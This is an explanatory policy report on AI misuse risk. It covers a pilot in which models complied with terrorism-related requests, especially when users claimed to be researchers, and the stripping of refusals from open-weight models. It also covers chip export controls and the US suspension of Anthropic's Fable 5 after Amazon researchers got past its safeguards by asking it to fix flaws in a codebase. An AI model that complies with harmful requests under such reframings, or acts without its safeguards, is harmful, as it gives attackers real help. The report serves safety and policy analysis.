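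About a third of the responses gave assistance beyond what an ordinary web search would return. The models refused outright 57% of the time, and in another 15% of responses they warned that the request was dangerous but answered it anyway. They refused about 80% of requests about explosives but complied with roughly two-thirds of those about planning and avoiding detection, perhaps because developers had expected questions about explosives and trained for them.

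The models complied 17% of the time when the user said they intended harm, and 42% of the time when the user asked for the same technical content but claimed to be doing research. A company that hosts a model can check such a claim through a trusted access programme, but no one checks it when the model runs on a private machine.

Third parties had removed the safety training from two of the 27 models. Anyone could download these two from mainstream websites, and they complied with 89% and 100% of the requests.

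Among models that still had their safety training, open-weight models weren't always less safe than hosted ones. Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, and Anthropic's hosted Claude were the safest, with China's MiniMax close behind. An open-weight developer can evidently train a model to refuse well, but it can't stop other people from undoing that training.

The pilot graded written answers, so it doesn't show whether anyone could have carried out an attack with the help they received. It also included only four hosted models, too few for a reliable comparison between the two groups. A persistent user would probably get help more often than the overall rate measured in the pilot, because they could rephrase a question or build up to it gradually.

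### The case for keeping open-weight models

Tech Against Terrorism's director considers removable safeguards a grave danger but does not oppose publishing weights. Organisations choose open-weight models because they are cheap, keep data private and make regulations easier to comply with. Governments and institutions that will never train a leading model can run a capable one on their own computers, under their own laws. The director wants developers to make refusals inseparable from a model's useful abilities, and thinks this research gets far too little money.

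UK AISI lists similar benefits and adds that nobody can change or withdraw a model once a user has downloaded it. This permanence makes a dangerous release impossible to undo, but it also protects honest businesses from suddenly losing a tool they rely on because of a developer's or government's decision, as happened to users of Anthropic's models in June 2026.

Open weights also help safety research. Casper and colleagues point out that the release of DeepSeek's R1 model let independent researchers study a system close to the frontier, and some of UK AISI's work on understanding models requires access to their weights. This partly addresses the earlier worry that restriction would leave academics unable to examine leading models. But a model that is a few months behind is good enough for much of this research, so researchers can benefit without developers publishing their most dangerous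 model immediately.

Moonshot also argues, in Maier's summary, that open access helps defenders, such as people checking old software that rarely gets a security review. Many of them would never qualify for a trusted access programme or would find the leading hosted models too expensive. But attackers get the same tool at the same time, so defenders gain overall only if they can find and fix flaws before attackers exploit them.

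### What can still be done with open weights?

A developer's last chance to withhold a model is just before publication, so testing is most useful then. Testers should examine the model as an attacker would use it, with its refusals removed. When Casper and colleagues reviewed the field, they knew of only one leading open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported fine-tuning it for harmful use as a test before release. Tech Against Terrorism's director wants every developer of a leading open-weight model to try to remove its safeguards and publish the test results. If the safeguards can be removed and the model is highly capable, the developer might have to limit or cancel the release.

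Developers can also release a model in stages, hosting it first and publishing the weights later. This gives outsiders time to test it, but recent intervals have been short. Moonshot's deadline for publishing K3's weights was 11 days after the model's launch, and the British and American evaluators released their preliminary findings four days before it. K3.1 Pro's interval was 12 days, and UK AISI published its comparison of that model with Mythos 5 on 8 December, about a month after the weights came out and too late to affect the decision to release them. Testing can prevent harm only if the developer waits for the results and is willing to act on them.

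A developer could prolong the intermediate stage by giving users only part of the model and running the rest on its own servers. Casper and colleagues consider this promising but unproven. Splitting the model slows it down, and attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing part. Encrypting the weights so that the model works only with the developer's cooperation is even further from practical use, because current methods can handle only models tens of thousands of times smaller than Kimi K3.

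Filtering the training data has the best evidence behind it, at least for biology. O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on data without text about dual-use biology. Their strictest filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list, or 8% to 9% of the total. A more precise filter used a classifier to check some of the flagged documents and keep the harmless ones. This filter took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

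The models trained on filtered data did badly on questions used as a proxy for knowledge relevant to biological weapons, but their other abilities did not suffer. They also resisted attempts to teach them the missing material with up to 300 million tokens of relevant text.

Filtering has a serious gap, because a model can use information it never learned in training. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could still answer dangerous questions when given a text containing the answer, and many current models can search the web for such texts. Attackers would still have to find the right material, which is harder for a novice than for an expert. The models in the experiment were also hundreds of times smaller than Kimi K3, and Casper and colleagues report that one attempt to apply filtering to gpt-oss was ineffective.

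Moonshot's experience suggests that filtering works less well against hacking. According to Maier, the company found that K3.1 Pro's skill at exploiting flaws came from security material in its general training data and security tasks among its practice exercises. Moonshot removed both before the open release but kept the ordinary programming material. This doubled the failure rate on the in-house test mentioned earlier, but the model still solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with the security material. Deeper cuts would probably have made the released model worse at programming.

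Moonshot says it doesn't want open-weight models to advance the frontier of hacking ability, and that K3.1 Pro is still behind hosted models that have been public for at least three months. Constantin also reports that a rival open-weight model, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, scored 85.7% on the same test. So publishing K3.1 Pro may have added little risk from exploit writing. It probably added more risk from attacks on whole networks, because UK AISI found no earlier open-weight model that matched Mythos 5 on its new ranges.

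Tamper-resistant training is meant to make safeguards hard to remove after a model is published, but the results so far are poor. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models, including five with added defences, and found a way to defeat every model's refusals without much loss of general ability. Developers of such defences often report that they withstand thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning, but Casper and colleagues found that outside testers usually break them within several hundred. Even if a defence lasts for thousands of steps, an attacker may need only a few minutes and tens of dollars to break it.

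That leaves the companies that distribute open-weight models or run them for customers. Tech Against Terrorism's director wants both to have legal or professional duties to prevent misuse. Casper and colleagues report that platforms such as Hugging Face, which offers huge numbers of models, already struggle to identify those that break their rules, and people keep uploading new ones. Researchers are working on statistical tests and hidden marks in the weights that could reveal which model an altered copy came from. These might help a platform find copies of a known dangerous model, but they can't remove copies from private machines.

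Duties on companies that run models look more promising for the largest models, because few people have the hardware to run them. These companies receive their customers' requests, so they can check identities, run classifiers and close accounts much as the developer of a hosted model can. They could refuse to run models stripped of their safeguards, or investigate customers who use such models heavily. Smaller models would escape these controls, as would states and groups with their own hardware, and a company in a country without such duties could take the customers that others turn away. Even so, companies that run models could do more than they do now. UK AISI reached K3.1 Pro through an API, where the company running it could have blocked the attacks, and met no refusals.

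## Can chip controls slow the spread of advanced AI?

Since 2022, the United States has tried to limit the chips that Chinese developers can use. The open-weight models that came closest to the best hosted ones in 2026 were Chinese, so slowing those developers would make everyone, including criminals, wait longer to download such models. The controls seem to slow Chinese developers somewhat, but smuggled chips and chips rented overseas supply a large share of China's computing power, and each ability gets cheaper to reproduce every year.

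### Why control chips?

Advanced AI chips are easier to control than model weights, because very few companies can make the chips, while anyone can copy a file of weights. Scharre (2024), in *Regulating AI Is Easier Than You Think*, pointed out that the chips for training the most advanced models came only from Taiwan and depended on technology from Japan, the Netherlands and the United States. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. A few governments can therefore decide who gets the chips, provided they agree. Scharre wanted them to let only authorised companies buy chips in bulk and only licensed developers train the most capable models.

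Large-scale training is also hard to hide because, as *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains, it often takes thousands of chips in a data centre that uses a lot of power. Chips are much easier to withhold than data, algorithms or trained models, because a supplier can refuse to deliver a chip. Chips are also easy to count. Epoch AI uses customs records to estimate each country's share of chip imports, and it estimated that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of one type of AI processor in the third quarter of 2026.

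These properties help governments control who trains a model, but not who uses it. A leading developer runs tens of thousands of chips for months to train a model, whereas UK AISI's successful attacks with Kimi K3.1 Pro cost about $42 each. No export rule can keep $42 worth of computing power from criminals, so chip controls affect them only by delaying the developers whose models they would download.

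### US controls on China

The US Commerce Department began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. A year later, it extended the restrictions to companies with headquarters in China, wherever they operate. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing scheme that also covered some model weights, but the Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the scheme. In December 2025, the government allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) estimates that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China under this policy by November 2026. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remained off limits.

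Throughout this period, a Chinese company could generally rent chips it was not allowed to buy. The rental was legal as long as neither the chips' owner nor the owner's parent company was headquartered in China.

A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts this. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide Chinese companies with more computing power than about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Linked data centres count as one. Data centres already over the limit have 90 days to get a licence to continue the service.

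The rule also requires licences for chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where the department sees a risk that buyers will pass chips on to China. Qualifying American-owned buyers in those countries are exempt, but other honest buyers now face delays and paperwork because of past smuggling.

### How restricted chips reach China

By Grunewald's estimate, smuggled chips and chips rented abroad probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power.

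The size of the smuggling trade is very uncertain. Analysts measure it in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would provide the same computing power. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates, with 90% confidence, that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, or roughly a third of China's total. Indictments and investigative reporting account for nearly 300,000, so the low end is much firmer than the high end, which depends on how much smuggling has gone undetected.

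Other estimates are consistent with large-scale smuggling, though they cover different periods. CNAS (2025), an American research organisation, estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives two estimates of China's total computing power, about 2.7 million H100-equivalents based on supply and 2.8 million based on demand. If those are right, Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled computing power would be closer to a quarter of the total than a third.

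Customs records provide some independent evidence of chip smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz interprets the difference as a possible sign of smuggling. Such figures can also differ for innocent reasons, such as differences in how countries record goods in transit.

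Megaspeed, a Singapore company, has rented Nvidia chips to Alibaba and other Chinese companies and has also been accused of smuggling. It reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth $4.6 billion or more, between 2023 and November 2025. When Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025, it found about 86,000 of the chips but not the other 50,000. Nvidia later said it had identified substantially all of them after visiting more warehouses, and Megaspeed denies smuggling.

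*After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026) describes how Megaspeed qualified for so many chips. A new Singapore-based owner took over the company three weeks after the 2023 controls on Chinese-headquartered companies, and four days later Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider. It had no customers at the time and ended that year with $5.7 million in cash. By the time the Commerce Department put it on a trade blacklist in November 2026, it had obtained several billion dollars' worth of chips.

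In March 2026, prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with smuggling AI servers to China. A Bangkok firm in that case reportedly received about $2.5 billion worth of servers. According to Grunewald, those servers would need more than 100 megawatts of data centre capacity, and all of Thailand has only a few hundred. In Singapore, the chief executive of Aperia, an Nvidia partner, has pleaded not guilty to running a smuggling operation.

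*Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) reports Michael Kratsios's accusation that Moonshot acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips, part of the Blackwell line, and used more of them in Thailand. According to Chinese financing filings that Grunewald cites, Moonshot also rents banned Nvidia servers inside China. The servers' owner is supposedly a drone distributor, and its supplier was part of an online alcohol business. Moonshot disputes this account.

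Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said for years that there was no evidence of chip smuggling. On 3 December 2026, he told the Senate Banking Committee he believed that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). In his written testimony, he said he believed Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it thought was diverting them to China, and that no company could stop smuggling alone (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). Senators pressed him on how many chips had gone to Megaspeed, but McGuire considers his answers evasive. Huang's testimony makes it hard to deny that smuggling happens, but it doesn't narrow the estimates of how many chips are smuggled.

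Better enforcement could reduce these leaks. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner (2026) discusses ways to verify a chip's location, which could alert regulators when a chip leaves the data centre that bought it. Governments can also close gaps in the law. McGuire notes that US rules still let companies sell AI chips to Chinese firms inside the United States without a licence, and that this may be how Megaspeed kept receiving chips after Nvidia put it on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025.

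### Do the controls slow Chinese developers?

Despite the leaks, Chinese developers are short of computing power. *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* (Shen, 2026) reports that Moonshot paused new subscriptions to Kimi K3 in July 2026, within days of launching the model, because it could not meet demand. The shortage limited how many people Moonshot could serve, which is more a commercial problem than a barrier to misuse. Once Moonshot had published the weights, an attacker could run K3 on someone else's chips.

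A shortage of computing power for training matters more. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer if it lost all access to overseas computing power, according to people familiar with its plans.

How much this would delay a dangerous ability depends on how much progress a developer makes with each release. If Moonshot took twice as long between releases but made the same amount of progress with each, it would advance at half its previous speed. At that speed, a developer that began five months behind a steadily advancing frontier would be 11 months behind after a year. If Moonshot instead made twice as much progress with each release, it would keep its previous speed, and the average wait for its next model would rise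 only from three months to six.

Either figure would be a substantial gain for defenders, but the report relies on anonymous sources to forecast the effect of a complete loss of access. The November rule still permits small amounts of rental, and larger amounts under licence, and it does not affect chips already in China. Moonshot is also only one developer. An attacker can use whichever suitable open-weight model appears first, so controls have to slow all the leading Chinese companies to delay attackers' access.

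The development of Kimi K3.1 Pro also suggests that chips matter. Moonshot needed about three months and a lot of extra computing power to turn K3 into K3.1 Pro, which could match Claude Mythos 5 at attacking networks. A company with fewer chips would probably have taken longer.

Zhipu's experience is harder to interpret. The company missed its planned November 2026 release of its next flagship model, GLM-5.5. One of The Business Times' sources attributed the delay partly to better defences against distillation, and said the new chip rule could push the release into 2027. The rule had only just taken effect, so the missed November date isn't good evidence that it works.

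### The falling cost of a fixed ability

Chip controls become less effective at restricting access to any particular AI ability as developers find ways to reach it with less computing power. If the amount required fell by two-thirds every year, a training run that costs $300 million today would cost $100 million after one year and about $11 million after three.

The best-known estimate of the actual rate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which studied models from 2012 to 2023. It found that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. At the central estimate, the computing power needed falls by a factor of about 2.8 a year, close to the round figure above. Over three years, however, the interval implies a fall by a factor of anywhere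 from about 6 to about 150.

| Time to halve | Fall per year | Cost of a $300 million run after one year | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 1.8 times | $166 million | $50 million |
| 8 months | 2.8 times | $106 million | $13 million |
| 5 months | 5.3 times | $57 million | $2 million |

These calculations assume that the price of computing power stays the same, so cheaper chips would reduce the costs further. The estimate also measures how well models predict text, which is only loosely related to how well they hack. Its data end before AI began doing much of the research at leading companies, so the current rate may well be faster. Zhipu says that a new design lets its GLM-5.4, with 750 billion weights, match models that have two to three trillion.

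At the central rate, a $300 million run would cost less than $10 million after a little over three years. That is the budget of a level 4 operation on the RAND scale, which many state-sponsored groups can mount. Few criminals would wait that long to train their own model, since they could probably download a similar one much sooner. Their access depends mainly on how soon a company that publishes weights can afford to train a model with the same ability.

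The United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China, according to Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*. A Chinese developer with a ninth of an American rival's training computing power and equally good methods would need about two years, at the central rate, to reproduce what the rival had done. But open-weight models lag by only four to seven months in hacking.

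Several things could explain the difference. National totals are a poor guide to how much computing power goes into one model, because companies also use their chips to serve customers and run experiments. Chinese developers can also learn from published research and use distillation to save some of the work of training. If distillation explains much of the difference, chip controls and defences against distillation are more useful together than either would be alone, because a developer short of chips has the most to gain from copying.

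### Self-reliance and lost sales

A common objection is that the controls push China to build its own chips. According to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), Jensen Huang and others in the industry argue that tighter controls would speed up China's progress towards self-reliance and waste a chance to keep it dependent on American computing power.

Chinese chipmakers have gained customers. They held 41% of China's market for AI servers in 2025, while Nvidia's share fell from about 95% in 2022 to 55%, according to Mills (2026), in *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling*. These figures come from a minor news site and may be unreliable. Even if they are right, a larger market share doesn't mean that domestic chips can replace everything the controls keep out. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used satellite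 images to study one of China's largest AI data centres. They estimate that it has about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world, and expect it to remain far behind until at least 2028.

Supporters of controls reply that the Chinese government wants self-reliance whatever Washington does, and is already trying to do without American chips for that reason. Rhodium Group's projections, which help to test the objection, compare strict enforcement with a looser policy that would let Chinese companies rent chips from large American cloud providers. The table shows how many times more computing power the United States would have than China in 2030.

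| US policy | China's chip production grows slowly | China's chip production grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Looser controls | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 17 times | 5 times |

Strict enforcement leaves the United States further ahead in both columns. The objection therefore holds only if strict enforcement would cause the rapid growth and looser controls would prevent it. Even then, the American lead in 2030 would be five times under either policy, and the lead in 2027 would be larger under strict enforcement, at 12 times compared with 7. These are one consultancy's projections, and they stop in 2030. The objection is stronger over a longer period, because American controls on finished chips would no longer threaten a China with a large chip industry of its own.

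The United States can try to prevent this by also restricting the machines that make chips. McGuire expects Congress to pass the MATCH Act by the end of 2026. The act would ban exports to China of ASML's immersion lithography machines, an older type than the ones that print the finest circuits.

Controls also reduce American companies' sales. Mills reports that China provided only 9% of Nvidia's revenue in the company's 2026 financial year, and that by May Nvidia was assuming no sales of data centre chips there in its forecast for the following quarter. But other buyers will take some of those chips. The Business Times reports that Asian data centres have begun approaching American clients to replace Chinese demand. A fair estimate of the loss would count only the sales Nvidia couldn't make elsewhere.

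Renting chips to Chinese companies through American cloud providers would recover some of this revenue. The provider could also see who was using the chips and cut them off, which a chip exporter can't do. But the customer would keep any model it had already trained.

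## What happened when the US government decided who could use a model?

In early June 2026, the US government was asking AI developers to share new models with it voluntarily. It then shut down Anthropic's two best models with one letter. The letter took effect within hours, but it also cut off American customers whom the government had not meant to exclude, and it did not affect foreign models with similar abilities. By July, the government was reportedly deciding which companies could use new models first.

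### A voluntary scheme

President Trump signed an executive order on AI on 2 June, two months after Anthropic alarmed officials by announcing Mythos Preview. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to design a framework for reviewing "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models qualified, using classified tests of hacking ability. Developers could then give the government up to 30 days' access before other trusted partners got the model, and work with officials to choose those partners. The access period was reportedly 90 days until companies lobbied against it, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

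All of this was voluntary. The order specifies that nothing in the scheme authorises mandatory licensing of new models, and it creates no rights that anyone could enforce in court.

### The Amazon report

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 a week later, on 9 June. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 beforehand and approved its release (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, Miami Herald).

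Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities, despite safeguards that should have kept it from looking for them. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the method as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws.

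Amazon told Anthropic promptly. *The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026) recounts that the government found out almost by accident. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding during a call with White House officials on another subject. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did that day. Jassy also stressed that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading model, including those from other companies.

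### The directive of 12 June

The next day, officials called Anthropic at 1:15 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take the models down, according to *Trump administration reignites its feud with Anthropic over latest AI models* (2026), a New York Times report reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer. Anthropic asked what the concern was. At 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence to give either model to any foreign national anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own foreign employees.

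Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Even a company that knew its own customers would have struggled to comply. A guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, points out that businesses build models into sales platforms and programming tools, which pass on employees' requests automatically. The developer may know which business is paying but not which person made the request.

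The New York Times report implied that the ban covered foreigners with US permanent residence, but Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* concludes from the regulations' definition that it did not. If that is right, Anthropic would have had to check immigration status as well as nationality.

### Was the bypass dangerous?

Anthropic spent the following two weeks testing other models on the flaws in Amazon's report. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could all identify them. Every model Anthropic tested could write the one exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, much weaker model. Kimi K2.7 is open-weight, so an attacker could have had this help without using Fable 5.

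Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but others came to similar conclusions. Several US officials told The New York Times that Amazon's document was misleading because GPT-5.5 had the same worrying capabilities. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of the research and found no risk beyond those posed by other public models. He said that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" thought the government's action had a factual basis, according to ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026).

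Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) reports that Stamos also led an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. More than 80 security specialists had signed it by 15 June. They argued that the bypass only allowed people to review code for security flaws, which is mainly defensive work, and that the ban took the best tools away from defenders. SC Media quotes them as saying that models of this class are "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. That may understate the ability of Mythos 5, which was far better than Opus 4.8 at writing Firefox exploits, but the Amazon report did not show anyone getting that ability out of Fable 5.

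The government had a reasonable case for acting quickly. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, so a broad enough bypass would have given the public access to abilities that Anthropic considered too dangerous to release. On 12 June, officials had a warning from a credible company and little time to find out how broad the bypass was. They could undo a shutdown but not a successful attack on a bank or power grid. David Sacks, an investor who had recently left his post as the White House's AI adviser, said officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem and that Amodei had refused. A person briefed on the conversations disputed this.

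Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, defended the decision to a House committee in July. He testified that it rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call" (S&P Global, 2026). He also said that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to.

This case supports a brief suspension of Fable 5 better than what the government did. A bypass of Fable 5's safeguards was no reason to ban Mythos 5, whose vetted users already worked without most of those safeguards. The government also did not restrict GPT-5.5. Some observers suspected retaliation, because the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic earlier in the year after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The suspicion is understandable, but the known facts also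 fit a hurried decision by people who had heard about only one model.

The government could have cleared this up by publishing its reasons. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the government did not disclose the order, the reason for it or its legal basis. The public learned the letter's contents because Reuters and Bloomberg obtained copies. Lutnick had cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, but he did not explain how. If Kessler's colleagues had evidence of something worse than the Amazon report, outsiders cannot assess it.

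To end the dispute, Anthropic trained the new classifier described earlier. It blocks Amazon's technique but also blocks more harmless requests than before, and Anthropic did not say how many more. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, one of the models that could find the same vulnerabilities. Unless the classifier also stops more serious techniques, it inconveniences honest programmers for almost no gain in security.

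### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick relied on two powers. One lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets the department tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for exports that might reach military intelligence services in certain countries. The department had often used such letters to stop chip sales to China.

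Applying these powers to a hosted model was new, because the user never receives the model. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that using cloud software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown also considers it unprecedented to use a power aimed at particular countries' intelligence services against all foreigners.

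The government's best reply may be that foreign companies can distil a model even if they only use it remotely. Harvard Law Review doubts that this is enough, because the rules do not treat giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program as an export, even though engineers can work backwards from it to the source code. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, is more sympathetic to the government. He finds the legal framework plausible and suggests that some of a model's answers, such as information needed for a cyberattack, might count as controlled technology. That would justify blocking those answers, but a ban on all foreign use would need proof that Anthropic's filters didn't work.

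An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority. The government lifted the controls a week later.

### From a ban to a list

The models came back in stages. On 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5 stayed banned for everyone for a few more days, although it had more safeguards than Mythos 5.

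On the same day, OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to about 20 customers at the government's request. The company said this kind of process should not "become the long-term default", according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026), an Associated Press report. OpenAI had received no export directive, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. The administration cleared the model for a broad launch on 8 July.

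Lutnick lifted the controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, prompt reports of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. Anthropic's foreign partners waited longer for Mythos 5. The European Union had negotiated for weeks for access and then lost it within days, according to Chatham House.

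In mid-July, CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) that the White House had begun to choose which organisations would get early access to new models. Its sources said that partners in schemes such as Project Glasswing and Daybreak would need explicit government approval. One said a new clearinghouse called Gold Eagle would make the choice. The June order had provided for a clearinghouse, but only to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes.

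A White House official denied that the government approves releases and told CNBC that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies". Kessler's testimony gives reason to doubt this. When a congressman asked how the government could make the next developer cooperate, he replied that companies now knew it had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". A developer that refuses a request after hearing this takes a considerable risk. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, calls the scheme voluntary in name only.

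Officials finished the framework on 1 August but did not publish it. They showed it to selected companies and generally left out smaller and open-source developers, according to Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. More than 25 organisations from the left and the right asked for its release, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that it was still unpublished on 10 September. Large developers could prepare for the government's tests while smaller rivals had to guess what the tests were. The plan would reportedly exempt lower-cost open models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). This would spare small developers a burden, but nobody can reverse the mistaken release of an open-weight model.

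The list of trusted partners caused confusion too. Without published criteria, a company left off the list can't tell whether it failed a security test, applied too late or lacked the right connections. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, summed up the arrangement as "No law. No process. No oversight." The Information describes a place on the list as one of the most sought-after privileges in corporate America. Early access can give a bank or software company weeks to find security flaws in its own systems before attackers have the same model, so an official who leaves a company off the list also leaves its customers more exposed.

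In late September, the White House also wanted US officials to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) could test them (Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). UK AISI had been one of the most effective testers of Fable 5's safeguards. If US reviews leave it less time to test a model before launch, developers and both governments will know less about the model when it is released.

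### What a government can and cannot switch off

The June directive took effect quickly. The letter came about four hours after the first call, and Anthropic had disabled both models by midnight. R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, argues that export controls can only work where there are physical chokepoints. The episode suggests they can also work for hosted models, since the government needed to reach only one company. Officials trying to stop chip smuggling, by contrast, have to follow thousands of servers through several countries.

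Choosing who would lose access was much harder. The government wanted to keep the models from foreign intelligence services, but its order covered every foreigner, including allied governments' cyber defenders. Jimmy Goodrich, a researcher at the University of California, called the order "not well thought-out" and noted that it barred Canadian and British staff at Anthropic from their own research (The Straits Times' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown* (2026)). Anthropic had no nationality checks, so the ban was then extended to Americans as well.

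Better identity checks would have made the ban narrower, but not necessarily more effective. A foreign intelligence service can use a front company or an American's account, as the trade in resold accounts shows. A nationality check most reliably stops people who answer it honestly. The 26 June list avoided some of this problem by naming the organisations allowed access instead of trying to identify everyone who wasn't. Such a list is workable for a few hundred infrastructure operators, but not for a product with hundreds of millions of users.

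The directive did not affect models from other countries. Kimi K2.7 remained available throughout the ban, and Moonshot announced the stronger Kimi K3 less than three weeks after the ban ended. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment told Axios that Chinese models would be an attractive back-up for some uses, especially models that people can run themselves (Axios, *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*, 2026). Every unexplained shutdown gives customers another reason to keep a back-up ready. Even Sacks, who had defended the directive, warned by the end of June that the country departed from its pro-innovation strategy "at our peril" (Axios, *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*, 2026).

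A government may still have good reason to stop a release when a hosted model is well ahead of everything people can download, because switching it off withholds something from attackers. In June, however, the US government switched off Fable 5 because of an ability that was already widely available.

### More durable legal powers

Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand information and require access to a model, which it can evaluate itself or through independent experts. If an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can tell the developer to reduce the risk. Where necessary, it can have the model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. A developer that disobeys faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever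 is higher. The Commission must hear the developer before imposing a fine, and the developer can challenge the decision in the EU's courts.

These powers cover any developer that offers a model in the EU, so they can apply to Moonshot as well as Anthropic. But the Commission can't retrieve copies that people have already downloaded, and its process is likely to be much slower than Lutnick's letter.

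How far the Act applies to research is unsettled. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. A company might keep its most capable model for its own researchers, or test agents that can reach the internet, and argue that the exemption applies. Under a broad reading, the Commission would have to wait until release to deal with a model that thieves or insiders could already misuse.

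The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026. If it becomes law, it will let the Commerce Department control foreigners' remote use of restricted technology. This would remove much of the legal doubt about the June directive, but the secrecy would remain. The department would still decide on its own evidence, and the 2018 export control law exempts such decisions from the usual court review of whether an agency acted reasonably, so a challenger generally has to show that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

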